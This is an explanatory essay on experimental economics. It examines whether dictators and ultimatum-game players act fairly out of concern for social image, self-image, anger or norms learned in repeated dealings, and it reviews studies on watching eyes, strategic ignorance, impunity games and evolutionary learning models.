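Suppose a dictator has 10 units, cares about money, and dislikes inequality more and more strongly as the gift x moves away from 5. We can write his payoff as

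10 − x − t(5 − x)²

where t measures how much he cares about fairness. Unless t is so small that he gives nothing, his best gift is 5 − 1/(2t). If t is 1, he gives 4.5, and if t is 5, he gives 4.9. No matter how large t is, he never gives exactly 5, because the last sliver of the gift costs him money and makes almost no difference to equality. An equal split is easy to explain if each missing unit costs him a fixed amount greater than 1, since there is then a sharp corner at 5. Andreoni and Bernheim consider that assumption too convenient.

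They assume instead that people differ in how fair-minded they are and like others to think them fair. The dictator's payoff becomes

U = F(10 − x, m) + t × G(x − 5)

F increases with the money he keeps and with m, his social image. G is highest when the split is equal. The audience can't see t, so it infers t from the gift, and m is the result of that inference.

A larger gift is convincing evidence of a high t only if less fair-minded people find it harder to make. This is true below 5, where an extra unit costs everyone the same money but also makes the split more equal, which a fair-minded person values more. Above 5, an extra unit makes the split less equal, so a more fair-minded person finds it harder to give. A gift of 7 therefore doesn't prove that someone is fairer than a person who gives 5.

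Moderately fair-minded people give less than half, but just enough to set themselves apart from people who care less. The most fair-minded would like to stand out too, but they don't go above 5, so they all give the same amount. The audience therefore judges each of them by the average fair-mindedness of the group.

This also explains why few people give slightly less than half. Suppose being seen as someone who gives 5, rather than slightly less, is worth 1.5 units to a dictator. If he gives 4.9, he saves 0.1 and loses 1.5. Leaving aside his own taste for fairness, he would have to give less than 3.5 for the saving to outweigh the damage to his image. The model also implies that more people give exactly half when they care more about their image, as they presumably do when others can identify them.

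### What if chance can take the blame?

Andreoni and Bernheim tested the model by giving dictators a way to hide selfish choices. Students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison divided 20 dollars in pairs, and at the end everyone in the room learned who the dictators were and what their recipients got. But in some games, there was a known probability p that a random division would replace the dictator's choice. In one condition, the recipient then got either nothing or the whole 20 dollars, with equal probability. In the other, she got either 1 dollar or 19. The audience saw what the recipient got, but not whether the dictator had chosen it.

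When p is high, chance is likely to set the split, so observers tend to attribute a low gift to chance rather than greed if it matches the amount chance can impose. The model therefore predicts a second cluster of gifts at that amount, which should grow as p rises, while the cluster at half shrinks.

In the condition where chance could impose 1 dollar, 69% of dictators gave half when p was zero, and only one of the 29 gave a dollar. When p was 75%, 34% gave half and 48% gave a dollar. In the condition where chance could impose nothing, the cluster at zero grew as p rose, and no one gave a dollar at any value of p. The clusters changed significantly as p rose from zero to 25% and again to 50%, but not between 50% and 75%.

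The one-dollar gifts are hard to explain in any other way. A dictator who wanted only money would give nothing, and no obvious notion of fairness calls for giving 1 dollar out of 20 in one condition but not in the other. These dictators were in effect paying a dollar for an excuse. The excuse was believable because, when p was 75%, about three-quarters of all one-dollar outcomes would have come from chance.

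The experiment also separates social image from self-image more cleanly than most. Dictators chose only after learning that their choice would decide the outcome. They could let others in the room blame chance, but they knew that chance had not decided it. Such an excuse protects a person's reputation without changing the facts on which he judges himself.

Andreoni and Bernheim do not try to distinguish concern for social image from concern about later dealings, and students whose names the whole room hears may expect to meet some of the others on campus. The public announcement may also explain why 57% of dictators in one condition and 69% in the other gave half when p was zero, compared with the usual 20 to 30%.

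The social-image model only partly applies to the ultimatum game. A fair offer is weaker evidence that the proposer is fair when the responder can refuse, so it should do less for the proposer's image. Yet equal splits are considerably more common in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game. Social image may help explain why proposers offer exactly half instead of 45%, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they offer close to half.

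Several ultimatum experiments have found that proposers become more selfish when a low offer could have an innocent explanation, for example when the responder doesn't know how much there is to divide. The responder's uncertainty makes it easier for proposers to look fair while keeping more, but it also makes a refusal less likely, because the responder can't tell that the offer is stingy. These experiments therefore don't isolate the effect of social image.

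### Do pictures of eyes make people generous?

If people are sensitive enough to being watched, a picture of eyes might change what they do. In 2005, Kevin Haley and Daniel Fessler reported that stylised eyes made people more generous in an economic game. A year later, Melissa Bateson and colleagues reported that people in a university coffee room were more likely to pay for their milk when a picture of eyes hung above the honesty box. According to *Reputation reminders*, the effect has since become one of the most hotly debated topics in psychology.

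The idea matters to the larger-game account because it would explain why people still behave fairly in private. If a drawing can trigger a concern for reputation, a promise of anonymity might not stop it.

The evidence that pictures of eyes increase giving in economic games has weakened as studies have accumulated. Nettle et al. (2013) combined seven dictator-game studies with 887 participants in total. The pictures did not reliably raise the average gift, but they increased the odds of giving something by a factor of 1.39. If 60% of people would give something without a picture, about 68% would with one.

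Two later meta-analyses found no effect on the average gift or on whether people gave anything. The Psychologist reports that the first combined 26 experiments with 2,700 participants, and the second combined 27 experiments with nearly 20,000. The effect sizes were 0.03 and 0.13. In SPSP's *Can Images of Watching Eyes Increase Generosity?*, one of the researchers explains that they did the analysis after several studies had failed to replicate the original findings.

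In *Breaking cover on the watching eyes effect*, Nettle (2022) accepts that the effect is fragile and short-lived in economic games, but objects that the negative meta-analysis left out studies in other settings, including the coffee room. Eyes may do more to prevent bad behaviour than to encourage generosity. A meta-analysis of 15 experiments, *Do ‘watching eyes’ influence antisocial behavior?* (2019), found that watching eyes reduced antisocial behaviour by 35%.

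Another possibility is that pictures of eyes increase giving only where somebody might really be watching. *A positive effect of flowers rather than eye images* reports a large online dictator game in which pictures of eyes made no difference and pictures of flowers produced the highest gifts. The researchers point out that online workers are often alone at their computers, so there is no plausible threat of being watched for a picture of eyes to remind them of.

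Almost all of this research concerns dictators and donors, but *Does eye-tracking have an effect on economic behavior?* reports a related test of the ultimatum game with a real recording device. It compared people who played while a machine tracked their eye movements with people who played without it. Neither offers nor acceptance rates differed noticeably.

These results provide little evidence against social image in general, since people who ignore a picture may still care a great deal about what a room full of classmates thinks of them. But the results do undermine the idea that concern for reputation is so easily triggered that it could keep offers high even when the proposer is alone.

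### Do participants believe that nobody can identify them?

Experiments that promise secrecy can test its effect only if participants believe the promise. A student who has just signed a list of names may doubt that the envelopes are untraceable. *Moral hypocrisy in economic games* suggests that ordinary double-blind procedures may not fully convince people, and describes Axel Franzen and Sonja Pointner's attempt to make anonymity more convincing with a method called randomised response.

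The principle is similar to the alibi in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment. Suppose each dictator privately draws a card before he fills in a form. If the card is red, he writes down the amount he wants to give, and if it is black, he writes down an amount picked at random. Anyone who reads "nothing" on the form can't tell which card the dictator drew. But the experimenters know how often black cards turn up, so they can still estimate how the whole group chose.

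With this stronger protection, dictators behaved even more selfishly than in a standard double-blind experiment. Some of the giving in earlier experiments may therefore have come from people who were not convinced that they were anonymous. *Hardnose the Dictator* (Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom, 2002) reports that roughly 40% of dictators still share in supposedly anonymous games. Some of them may also have doubted their anonymity, although self-image could also explain gifts in private.

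Such doubts could also have weakened the effect of secrecy in Bolton and Zwick's ultimatum game. If some players suspected that the experimenters could identify them, complete privacy would have produced a larger rise than the one from 30% to 46%. But doubts about anonymity cannot explain the impunity game, where proposers kept the larger share even though they were not anonymous.

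## Do people act fairly to keep a good opinion of themselves?

Some dictators give money away even when they believe that nobody can trace the gift. They may want the other person to have it, but they may also want to avoid thinking less of themselves for keeping everything. A puzzle for the second explanation is that people presumably already know what they are like. If a man knows how generous he is, neither giving away 5 nor keeping all 10 should change his opinion of himself.

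Economists who study self-image assume that people are unsure of their own character and judge it partly by what they do, much as they would judge someone else. Ronit Bodner and Drazen Prelec call this self-signalling. In their model, a choice has ordinary consequences, such as money, and also gives people good or bad news about their own character. *Identity, Morals, and Taboos* (Benabou and Tirole, 2011) builds a general theory of moral behaviour on the same idea.

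A person can learn about himself from a past choice only if he no longer fully remembers why he made it. Bénabou and Tirole (2009) point out in *Over My Dead Body* that if he remembered perfectly that he gave in order to feel generous, the gift would no longer make him feel generous. Imperfect memory is a plausible assumption, since *Identity as Self-Image*, a survey of this research by Bénabou and Henkel (2025), cites experiments in which people remembered their moral acts better than their selfish ones.

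A model of self-image, in which the player's own later self judges the player, uses much the same mathematics as a model of social image, in which a stranger does. The two therefore make many of the same predictions, and experimenters have to ensure that nobody else can judge the player to tell them apart.

### Why would anyone avoid a free fact?

Suppose a player can take 6 units or 5, and taking 5 leaves the other player much better off. Half the population is fair-minded and always takes 5. The other half cares only about money and self-image. Each player later forgets his motives but remembers his choice, and he knows how both kinds of people behave. Being certain that he is fair-minded would be worth 1.5 units to him, and a lower probability would be worth proportionally less, so a probability of one-half would be worth 0.75.

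Out of 60 people, all 30 fair-minded ones share, and so do 15 of the 30 selfish ones. Someone who remembers sharing puts the chance that he is fair-minded at 30 in 45, or two-thirds, and believing this is worth 1 unit to him. Sharing also means giving up 1 unit, so the selfish players have no reason to change what they do. If fewer of them shared, sharing would be stronger evidence of being fair-minded, and more of them would want to do it. In total, 75% of people share, although only half care about the other player.

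Now suppose nobody knows at first whether the two players' interests conflict. There is an even chance that they conflict, as before, and an even chance that taking 6 is better for both players. Anyone can check for free. Fair-minded people want to know, but 6 of the 30 are in a hurry and take 6 without checking. The table shows what happens when the selfish players respond. The last column gives a selfish player's money plus the value of his self-image.

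| What the player does | Fair-minded | Selfish | Chance that he is fair-minded | Total payoff if selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't check, takes 6 | 6 | 14 | 30% | 6.45 |
| Checks, finds no conflict, takes 6 | 24 | 16 | 60% | 6.9 |
| Checks, finds a conflict, takes 5 | 24 | 12 | 67% | 6 |
| Checks, finds a conflict, takes 6 | 0 | 4 | 0% | 6 |

A selfish player who checks has an even chance of ending up with 6.9 or 6. That averages 6.45, the same as he gets by not checking, so 14 of the 30 selfish players don't check. When there is a conflict, only 36 of the 60 people share, or 60% instead of 75%.

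Greed can't explain this drop, because someone who wants only money takes 6 whether or not he knows the facts. A taste for fairness can't explain it either, because checking is free and someone who truly prefers to share when it helps the other player will always check. Only someone who shares partly to think well of himself would share if he knew the facts but prefer not to know them.

Ignorance works as an excuse because some fair-minded people also fail to check. If they all checked, ignorance would prove that a player was selfish. Grossman and van der Weele (2017), in *Self-Image and Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions*, analyse a fuller model of the same kind, in which ignorance makes the evidence about a person's preferences less clear, so he can go on believing that he would have behaved well if he had known.

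### Do proposers want to be fair or to look fair?

In an ordinary ultimatum game, the proposer knows the sum, so he can't avoid knowing what half of it is. In *Experimental results on ultimatum games with incomplete information* (1993), Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel told only the proposer the sum, which was anything from 1 to 6 marks. A responder offered 1 mark couldn't tell whether it was half of 2 marks or a sixth of 6. Proposers with large sums tended to offer well under half, an amount that would have been fair or generous if the sum had been small.

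In *Fairness in Ultimatum Games with Asymmetric Information and Asymmetric Payoffs* (1996), John Kagel, Chung Kim and Donald Moser had players divide 100 chips and hid the chips' value, rather than their number, from some players. In one version, each chip was worth 30 cents to the proposer and 10 cents to the responder, so splitting the chips equally gave the proposer $15 and the responder $5. To split the money equally, the proposer had to offer 75 chips. When only the proposers knew what the chips were worth, they offered about half of them, and responders seldom refused. Responders who also knew the values refused more often.

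In *Being Fair or Appearing Fair* (1995), Madan Pillutla and Keith Murnighan likewise found that proposers offered less when responders did not know the sum being divided. Some proposers even described their small offers as fair.

These results are hard to reconcile with the self-image explanation. A proposer knows how stingy he is being even when the responder doesn't know the sum. If he offered half mainly to keep a good opinion of himself, he should still offer about half when the sum is hidden. Fear of refusal and social image both predict the lower offers, and fear of refusal may be enough to explain them. Suppose responders accept an offer of 2 out of 10 only 30% of the time when they know the sum, but 90% of the time when they don't. The proposer's average earnings from that offer rise from 2.4 to 7.2 when the sum is hidden, well above the 5 he can get from an equal split.

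A defender of the self-image explanation could reply that the proposer also deceives himself. A man who hands over half the chips can tell himself that he split them equally, which is true in a way. This reply seems reasonable for the chips, but somebody who offers 1 mark out of 6 can't tell himself the same thing.

### Do dictators avoid the facts?

The results favour self-image when the proposer is the one who lacks information. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published the best-known experiment in 2007, using a dictator game much like the example above. Option A paid the dictator 6 dollars and option B paid him 5. If the two players' interests conflicted, the recipient got 1 dollar from A and 5 from B. Otherwise she got 5 from A and 1 from B, so A was better for both.

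Nineteen dictators knew that option A paid them more but option B was better for the other player, and 74% of them chose B. Another 32 knew only that there was an even chance of this conflict, and they could click a button to find out whether it applied. Only 56% clicked. Of those who didn't, 87% chose A.

Bénabou and Henkel consider two reasons for not clicking. Some dictators may have a fairly good opinion of themselves and not want to risk it by finding out how they would behave. Others may suspect that they would be selfish and want to avoid facing it. The survey supports the second reason, since nearly everyone who stayed ignorant took the larger payment.

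The original samples were small, but many researchers have repeated the experiment. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies with 6,531 participants. On average, 40% avoided the information, and being able to avoid it reduced altruistic behaviour by 15.6 percentage points. The invented figures in the example, 33% and 15 points, are similar, but other invented figures would have matched less well.

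In the original experiment, the experimenters could link each choice to a person, so dictators may have wanted an excuse for the experimenters rather than for themselves. Tara Larson and Monica Capra therefore ran a double-blind version, and 53% of the dictators still avoided the information. Lauren Feiler had the same people decide both with and without the chance to stay ignorant. Some of them chose the generous option when they had to know the facts but avoided the facts when they could. The self-image explanation depends on such people, because someone who keeps the money in any case has less use for an excuse.

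Dictators may also not click because they are confused or lazy. Koppel and colleagues (2025) found that 22% of participants misunderstood important aspects of a dictator game, and a button is easy to ignore. Christine Exley and Judd Kessler measured how much confusion and laziness matter by giving the dictator's payment to a third participant instead of the dictator. The recipient's payoffs, the button and the timing stayed the same, but the dictator no longer had a selfish choice to excuse.

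In the ordinary version, between 62% and 73% of participants avoided the information. Fewer did in the control version, but the number was still large. Exley and Kessler conclude that self-image accounts for about 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Very roughly, then, between one in eight and one in four dictators avoid the facts to protect their self-image, and a larger group avoids them for other reasons.

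Three further experiments let dictators avoid information about their own payoff, or about both players' payoffs. Far fewer avoided it than when it covered only the recipient's payoff. General laziness would not explain that difference, although people are no doubt more curious about their own money than about a stranger's.

People are also more likely to stay ignorant when their ignorance looks innocent. In *Strategic ignorance and the robustness of social preferences* (2014), Zachary Grossman found that 45% of dictators stayed ignorant when they had to click to learn the facts, 25% when they had to click either way, and only 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant. The model predicts this fall, because a busy or careless person can easily forget to click for information, but hardly anyone clicks to refuse it by accident. Some of the fall must be due to inertia, since people also tend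 to accept whatever happens without a click.

All this evidence comes from dictator games. The desire for a good self-image probably raises offers less in ultimatum games, because a proposer who also fears rejection learns less about his own character from making a fair offer.

### What does a dictator buy with a paid exit?

People sometimes pay to avoid a choice. In *What you don't know won't hurt me* (2006), Dana and two colleagues gave dictators 10 dollars to divide and then offered to let them leave the game. A dictator who left got 9 dollars, and the recipient got nothing and never learned that there had been a game. About a third of the dictators left.

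A dictator who cared only about their own money would have stayed and kept all 10 dollars. One who was happy to end up with 9 could have stayed and given the recipient a dollar. So preferences about how much money each person gets can't explain why anyone would leave, even if the dictator cares a lot about the recipient's share.

Dictators who paid a dollar to leave the ordinary game evidently cared about what the recipient would think or expect. Leaving might also have protected their self-image, since a dictator who leaves has never actually refused to share. In another version, the recipient would not learn about the game even if the dictator stayed, because any gift was included in her payment for a different task. Almost nobody paid to leave that version, although keeping everything was just as selfish and a dictator who wanted an excuse to protect his self-image should still have been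 willing to buy one.

This experiment is sometimes grouped with the avoided-information experiments as evidence for self-image, but it is better evidence for social image. It is also in some tension with Winking's finding that dictators gave about as much whether or not the recipient knew what they had done. The two results could both hold if people pay to avoid a recipient's expectations but don't give much more when they can't avoid them.

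### Can accepting a low offer damage a responder's self-respect?

A responder may also learn something about herself from her choice. If she accepts 1 out of 10, she may come to see herself as someone who lets others push her around. Bénabou and Tirole model why people turn down "insultingly low" offers, although their players are business partners, spouses or political groups rather than strangers in a laboratory.

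Suppose two partners can produce 9 units together, while the strong partner could produce 6 alone and the weak one 2. The strong partner needs at least 6 to stay, so he can offer the weak one at most 3. That is more than the 2 she would get alone, so they would agree if only money counted. But by accepting 3 she admits that she is the weak partner. If they split up, she may later forget who was to blame for the poor results and think she is as likely to be the strong partner as the weak one. She then expects to produce 4 on average, halfway between 2 and 6.

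Let s be the weight she puts on how good her prospects feel, relative to the money itself. Accepting 3 is worth 3 + 3s, since she receives 3 and expects it. Splitting up is worth 2 + 4s, because she will get 2 but can hope for 4. If s is above 1, she turns down the best offer the strong partner is willing to make, and both lose money. If she has an even chance of remembering the truth, she can expect to hope for only 3 on average. Splitting up is then worth 2 + 3s, so she accepts.

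The model explains refusals without assuming that people want to punish the other side or equalize the shares. It also predicts more breakdowns when one partner is much more productive than the other. But an ordinary ultimatum offer carries no information about the responder's abilities, especially when the roles are assigned at random. So to apply the model to the responder, we have to assume she is protecting her idea of how she lets people treat her.

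### Do responders refuse when it costs the proposer nothing?

The impunity game comes close to isolating that motive, because a refusal costs the responder her share but leaves the proposer's untouched. Refusing 2 out of 10 reduces the difference between their payoffs from 6 to 0 in the ultimatum game, but increases it from 6 to 8 in the impunity game. A responder who dislikes inequality or wants the proposer to lose money should therefore accept. She might still refuse in order to tell him what she thinks of his offer, unless he never learns about the refusal.

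| Possible reason for refusing a low offer | Ultimatum game | Impunity game, proposer learns of refusal | Impunity game, proposer never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of unequal shares | Yes | No | No |
| Wish to make the proposer lose money | Yes | No | No |
| Wish to tell the proposer off | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anger that overrides the consequences | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

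When Bolton and Zwick ran their impunity game, responders refused none of the unequal offers in the last five rounds. But *The private rejection of unfair offers and emotional commitment* (Yamagishi, Horita and colleagues, 2009) reports three studies, with different procedures, in which about 30 to 40% of responders refused unfair offers in the impunity game, roughly half as many as in the ultimatum game. Responders in the impunity game refused about as often when the proposer would never find out.

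Yamagishi and colleagues conclude that neither inequality aversion nor reciprocity can explain such refusals. They suggest that anger or moral disgust makes people disregard the immediate consequences and behave consistently, which preserves their integrity and, over time, gives them a reputation for not accepting unfair treatment. The comparison with the ultimatum game suggests that up to half of ordinary refusals depend on their effect on the proposer.

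Ma, Li and colleagues (2012) object in *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* that even when refusals were meant to be private, the Japanese participants could have suspected that the experimenters knew what they chose. In two of the studies, an experimenter took each sealed envelope from the participant and later gave it back, and in the third a computer recorded the choices.

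They ran their own impunity games with 427 students at a Chinese university. Each student took an envelope containing an offer and the money, usually 2 yuan out of 10, and went alone into a cubicle. Those who accepted pocketed the money, and those who refused left it in the envelope. They then sealed the envelope and dropped it into a ballot box. For some students, an experimenter sat in the cubicle and watched. These are the shares of students who refused 2 yuan:

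| | Proposer learns of refusal | Proposer never learns |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter watches | 59% | 58% |
| Nobody watches | 53% | 31% |

More than half of the students refused with either audience alone, but only 31% refused without any audience. Social image therefore seems to explain a large part of the refusals in the impunity game. It can't explain the 31% who refused without an audience unless some of them doubted their privacy, which would have been difficult with a ballot box and an empty cubicle. The money at stake was only about 30 US cents, so these students gave up little by refusing. The proposers were also fictitious, although the students believed they were real.

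The students also marked how they would respond to every possible offer, without being paid for these answers. In the completely private condition, 36% said they would refuse 2 out of 10, 8% would refuse an equal split, and 24% would refuse 8. Anger at a stingy proposer can't explain refusing 8. Some of these students may have disliked the inequality, since a refusal would leave the proposer ahead by 2 instead of behind by 6. Others may have felt that only a greedy person would take so much. Because the answers were hypothetical, students could easily feel principled by refusing, without giving up any money.

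A Dutch experiment comes much closer to Bolton and Zwick's result. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* (2023), Buskens, Kovacic and colleagues had 156 students play with changing partners for 48 rounds, half of the ultimatum game and half of the impunity game. Proposers offered either an equal split or 20% without knowing which game the responder was playing, so responders had no reason to expect worse offers in one game than in the other. At the end, proposers learned only their total earnings, so they could not tell whether anyone had refused their offers in the impunity game.

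Responders refused 33.3% of the unfair offers in the ultimatum game but only 6.5% in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps their share even if the responder refuses. Most of the ultimatum game refusals in this experiment therefore depended on the proposer's loss, and self-image can explain few of them.

Yamagishi and colleagues had attributed the earlier disagreement to wording, because Bolton and Zwick did not describe the responder's choice as accepting or rejecting. That can't be the whole explanation, since Buskens and colleagues did use those words. Repetition doesn't explain it either, since the 15 people in *Neural correlates of the rejection of unfair offers in the impunity game* (Takagishi and colleagues, 2009) played ten rounds and refused about 45% of unfair offers. The Dutch students switched back and forth between two games, which may have made it obvious that refusing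 in one of them achieved nothing. Students in the Chinese experiment played only one kind of game. The high refusal rates also come from Japan and China, and the low ones from the United States and the Netherlands, but the experiments differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to country.

### Are the people who refuse also the people who give?

If people refuse unfair offers because they value fairness, those who refuse should also tend to be generous when they have the money. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game*, tested this by having the same people play several games. They found that refusing unfair offers did not correlate with giving in the dictator game, cooperating in the prisoners' dilemma or returning money in the trust game.

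This is evidence against strong reciprocity, which treats rewarding fairness and punishing unfairness as two sides of one preference. The researchers conclude from participants' post-game answers that people refuse unfair offers to avoid having an inferior status imposed on them. Because a person can have this kind of pride without being kind, the explanation does not require people who punish unfairness to also reward fairness.

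*Is costly punishment altruistic?* (Brethel-Haurwitz, Stoycos and colleagues, 2016) compared exceptionally altruistic adults with ordinary ones. The altruists did not refuse unfair offers more often. People who described themselves as more altruistic on a questionnaire did refuse more often, but they had not necessarily behaved more altruistically, since the exceptional altruists scored no higher on it than anyone else. Refusals may therefore go with a flattering self-image, but the questionnaire may also reflect how people like to present themselves to researchers.

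The Dutch students fit this pattern less well. Buskens and colleagues used a separate task to measure how people divided money between themselves and others. Those who gave weight to the other person's payoff refused 46% of unfair ultimatum offers, compared with 27% for the rest. A taste for fairness thus predicts refusals in one set of experiments but not in another. Even in the Dutch data, something other than generosity must explain the refusals by people who put little weight on others' payoffs.

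People who want to avoid inferior status may resent looking inferior to the proposer as much as feeling inferior, so their motive need not be purely about self-image. The Chinese experiment suggests that both looking and feeling inferior matter, because the refusal rate fell by almost half when nobody else could know about the refusal but stayed well above zero.

### Is it self-respect or anger?

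Dislike of inequality is easy to separate from the other explanations because it can't explain why responders refuse small offers in the impunity game, where the proposer keeps his money even if the responder refuses. It also can't explain Güney and Newell's finding that responders are less willing to accept 2 from a proposer who could have offered 5 than from a coin flip. The split is equally unequal in both cases, but only the proposer's offer can be an insult. However, neither self-image nor anger alone explains why refusals are so much rarer when the proposer keeps his money.

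The strongest evidence against anger as an explanation for refusals comes from Buskens and colleagues. Their participants refused unfair offers far less often in the impunity game than in the ultimatum game, even though they reported more anger about them. The researchers also measured activity in the muscles that people use to frown. Unfair offers made some participants frown slightly more, but frowning did not predict who would refuse in the ultimatum game.

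Brain imaging supports the same conclusion. *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes* (2015) reports that people refused more offers in the ultimatum game than in the impunity game. It also reports that in both games, receiving and refusing unfair offers was accompanied by activity in the anterior insula, a region that researchers associate with negative emotions. If the emotional reaction is present in both games, it can't account for the difference in refusals.

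Anger could still account for the remaining refusals in the impunity game, which are the ones that matter for self-image. The Dutch data can't be used to test this, because only eight of the participants with recording equipment ever refused in that game, 24 times in all, which was too few to analyse. Participants also reported their feelings only after all the rounds, and their average anger never exceeded 1.56 on a scale from 0 to 4. Stronger anger might have had more effect. Ma and colleagues attribute the private refusals in their study to negative emotions, but they did not measure emotions because a follow-up questionnaire could have made the students feel less anonymous.

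People may reject fewer unfair offers if they can express their anger another way. In an experiment by Samahita (2017) that Tham et al. describe, responders accepted unfair offers slightly more often when they could tell an experimenter how they felt. Anger explains this result if complaining makes people less angry. Self-image also explains it, since a responder who has called the offer unfair can take the money without feeling that she has given in.

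Anger and self-respect may be compatible explanations. In the account by Yamagishi and colleagues, anger makes a responder refuse, and refusing protects her integrity. She need not be thinking about her self-image at the time, just as a hungry person can eat without thinking about nutrition.

Experimenters could use Grossman's button to separate self-image from anger. In one version of the impunity game, the responder would click to refuse a low offer, and in another she would click to accept it. A responder who refuses low offers to protect her self-image should find it easier to accept when she can do so by doing nothing, because doing nothing is weaker evidence of what she is like. A responder who refuses out of anger should click to refuse anyway. Inertia would also reduce refusals in the first version, so the experimenters would need to measure its effect separately, perhaps with low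 offers made by a computer.

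## Are one-shot players following rules learned in repeated dealings?

People who refuse a low offer in private may be angry or protecting their self-respect, but neither motive explains why an offer of 2 out of 10 provokes them. The economist Ken Binmore, who wrote *Learning To Be Imperfect* with John Gale and Larry Samuelson, traces the reaction to norms from everyday bargaining, where people often benefit from refusing a bad deal. He thinks a laboratory session ends long before people could learn to drop these norms.

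### From everyday life to the laboratory

Everyday life is a repeated game, and repeated games have many equilibria. In *The Origins of Fair Play*, Binmore (2007) relies on the folk theorem, a result in game theory from the 1950s. If people play a game together indefinitely, are patient and can see what the others do, almost any way of playing it can be a Nash equilibrium. The main requirement is that nobody gets less than he could secure if the others did their worst.

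Two neighbours, for example, can each help the other or not. Each gets 2 units a day if both help and 1 if neither does. If only one helps, he gets 0 and the other gets 3. On a single day, each does better by not helping, whatever the other does. But if each stops helping for good once the other fails to help, a neighbour who doesn't help gains 1 unit that day and loses 1 on every later day. He then gains nothing on average by not helping, as long as the chance of another day is at least one-half.

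The neighbours could also keep up many other arrangements, such as taking turns, or one of them helping a little more often than the other. They need some way to settle on one, just as drivers need to settle on a side of the road. Binmore argues that fairness norms evolved for this purpose among foragers, who had no leaders to decide for them. People still use these norms to decide how much of a popular dish each person takes or whose turn it is to wash up, usually without noticing that there was anything to decide.

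An experimenter's instructions can trigger a norm learned in repeated dealings, even in a one-shot game to which it is not adapted. Binmore compares this with a young jackdaw that the zoologist Konrad Lorenz saw go through all the motions of bathing on a marble-topped table. Lorenz learned a lot about which parts of bathing are instinctive, but he would have been wrong to conclude that birds benefit from bathing on marble.

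In *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way*, Binmore and Swierzbinski (2006) expect most people to learn what earns them the most in a new game if they have enough time and enough money at stake. In experiments on shared projects, for example, novices cooperate somewhat more than half the time, but about 90% stop cooperating after practice. The ultimatum game is different because every split, including the equal one, is a Nash equilibrium, so players who arrive with a norm of equal shares have little to learn.

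### Why does practice change so little?

Real players don't all follow the norm, so some responders lose money by refusing low offers. Andreozzi (2022), in *Ken Binmore*, shows why they may be slow to change, using a game in which the proposer either splits 4 euros equally or keeps 3 and offers 1. Nine-tenths of proposers make the equal offer, and nine-tenths of responders refuse the low one. A proposer who switches to the low offer earns 3 euros one time in ten, or 0.30 on average, instead of 2. A responder who starts accepting low offers gains 1 euro one time in ten, or 0.10 on average. So proposers who break the norm lose 1.70 euros per game, while responders who keep to it lose only 0.10.

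If people learn faster when they have more to lose, proposers who make low offers will stop making them long before the responders who refuse them start accepting. Once low offers have disappeared, responders lose nothing by being willing to refuse them. The equal split can then last as long as more than a third of responders would refuse the low offer.

Binmore and Swierzbinski illustrate how long a norm can last with a simulation from Binmore's work with Gale and Samuelson. Large populations of proposers and responders divide 40 dollars. They follow replicator dynamics, except that a few players keep picking up strategies suited to some other game. Proposers start by offering about 33 dollars, as if that were the custom in their society. They end up offering 10, but the population takes some 5,000 iterations to move significantly from its starting point, whereas laboratory experiments typically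 allow about ten rounds.

The difference may be smaller than it appears from these numbers. In the calculations that Gale and colleagues describe, only about one player in a hundred has a chance to change strategy in each iteration. If the same was true of this simulation, each player had about 50 such chances before offers moved much. Most experiments allow fewer, but Avrahami and colleagues' participants played 100 rounds, and equal sharing did not decline sharply until the last few.

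The simulation is also better at explaining why a norm lasts than why it is fair. If an offer of 33 out of 40 can survive for thousands of iterations, the model gives no reason why people should start from half. Even when Gale and colleagues start everyone at the equal split, offers fall to 10, a quarter of the sum, although that figure depends on the kinds of mistakes they assume. They expect norms from ordinary bargaining to be more generous, because ordinary proposers seldom have all the power. In the very long run, they expect random shocks to bring offers down to the minimum.

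The learning account gets some independent support from the best-shot game, in which two players can contribute to something that benefits both. In Gale and colleagues' simplified version, the first player can contribute, which leaves him with 0.4 and the second player with 3.7. If he doesn't, the second player can either contribute, which reverses these payoffs, or refuse, which leaves both with nothing. The first player does better by contributing only if second players would otherwise refuse at least 89% of the time, compared with a third of the time in Andreozzi's game, so learning should undermine the threat of refusal much more easily. In experiments by Prasnikar and Roth, play in the best-shot game was consistent with the subgame-perfect prediction, in which the second player contributes and gets the smaller payoff.

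This result counts against a simple dislike of unequal payoffs, which should have led second players to refuse. It doesn't rule out a concern for fairness that depends on intentions. A first player who declines to contribute passes up an outcome just as unequal in the other direction, and Güney and Newell's responders were also more forgiving when the proposer's only alternative was to give most of the money away.

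### Are refusals a habit or a preference?

Eckel and Gintis (2009), in *Blaming the Messenger*, object that an equilibrium with fair offers can't explain actual refusals, because responders in such an equilibrium never receive a low offer. In experiments, responders do receive low offers and often refuse them. Gale and colleagues agree that such refusals can't persist in equilibrium and treat them as a stage in a learning process. If so, responders should refuse low offers less often with practice, but Cooper and Dutcher found that they refuse them more often.

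Larger incentives don't eliminate refusals either. Eckel and Gintis cite an experiment by Munier and Zaharia in which French participants divided about 7 dollars in five games and 50 times as much in five others. The smallest share that responders would accept fell only from about 34% to 29%. With the larger sum, responders turned down offers of up to about 100 dollars.

Eckel and Gintis also point out that responders reject fewer low offers when they know a computer generated them. This is weaker evidence against Binmore, because a norm from everyday bargaining is presumably about how people should treat each other, and a computer's offer may not trigger it.

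Eckel and Gintis agree with Binmore that players look for cues about what kind of situation they are in and apply the norm that goes with it. But they think the norm changes what a player wants. On their account, a responder refuses an offer of 2 units because she values upholding the norm more than the 2 units. Her refusal is therefore not a mistake she needs to unlearn, though she will refuse less often if refusing costs her more.

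What people consider fair can change within a session. In an experiment by Harrison and McCabe that Eckel and Gintis describe, responders who received unusually low offers lowered the minimum they would accept. Gale and colleagues mention another bargaining experiment, in which researchers first steered different groups towards different divisions of the money. Participants afterwards tended to call their own group's division fair, which suggests that the sense of fairness partly follows habit.

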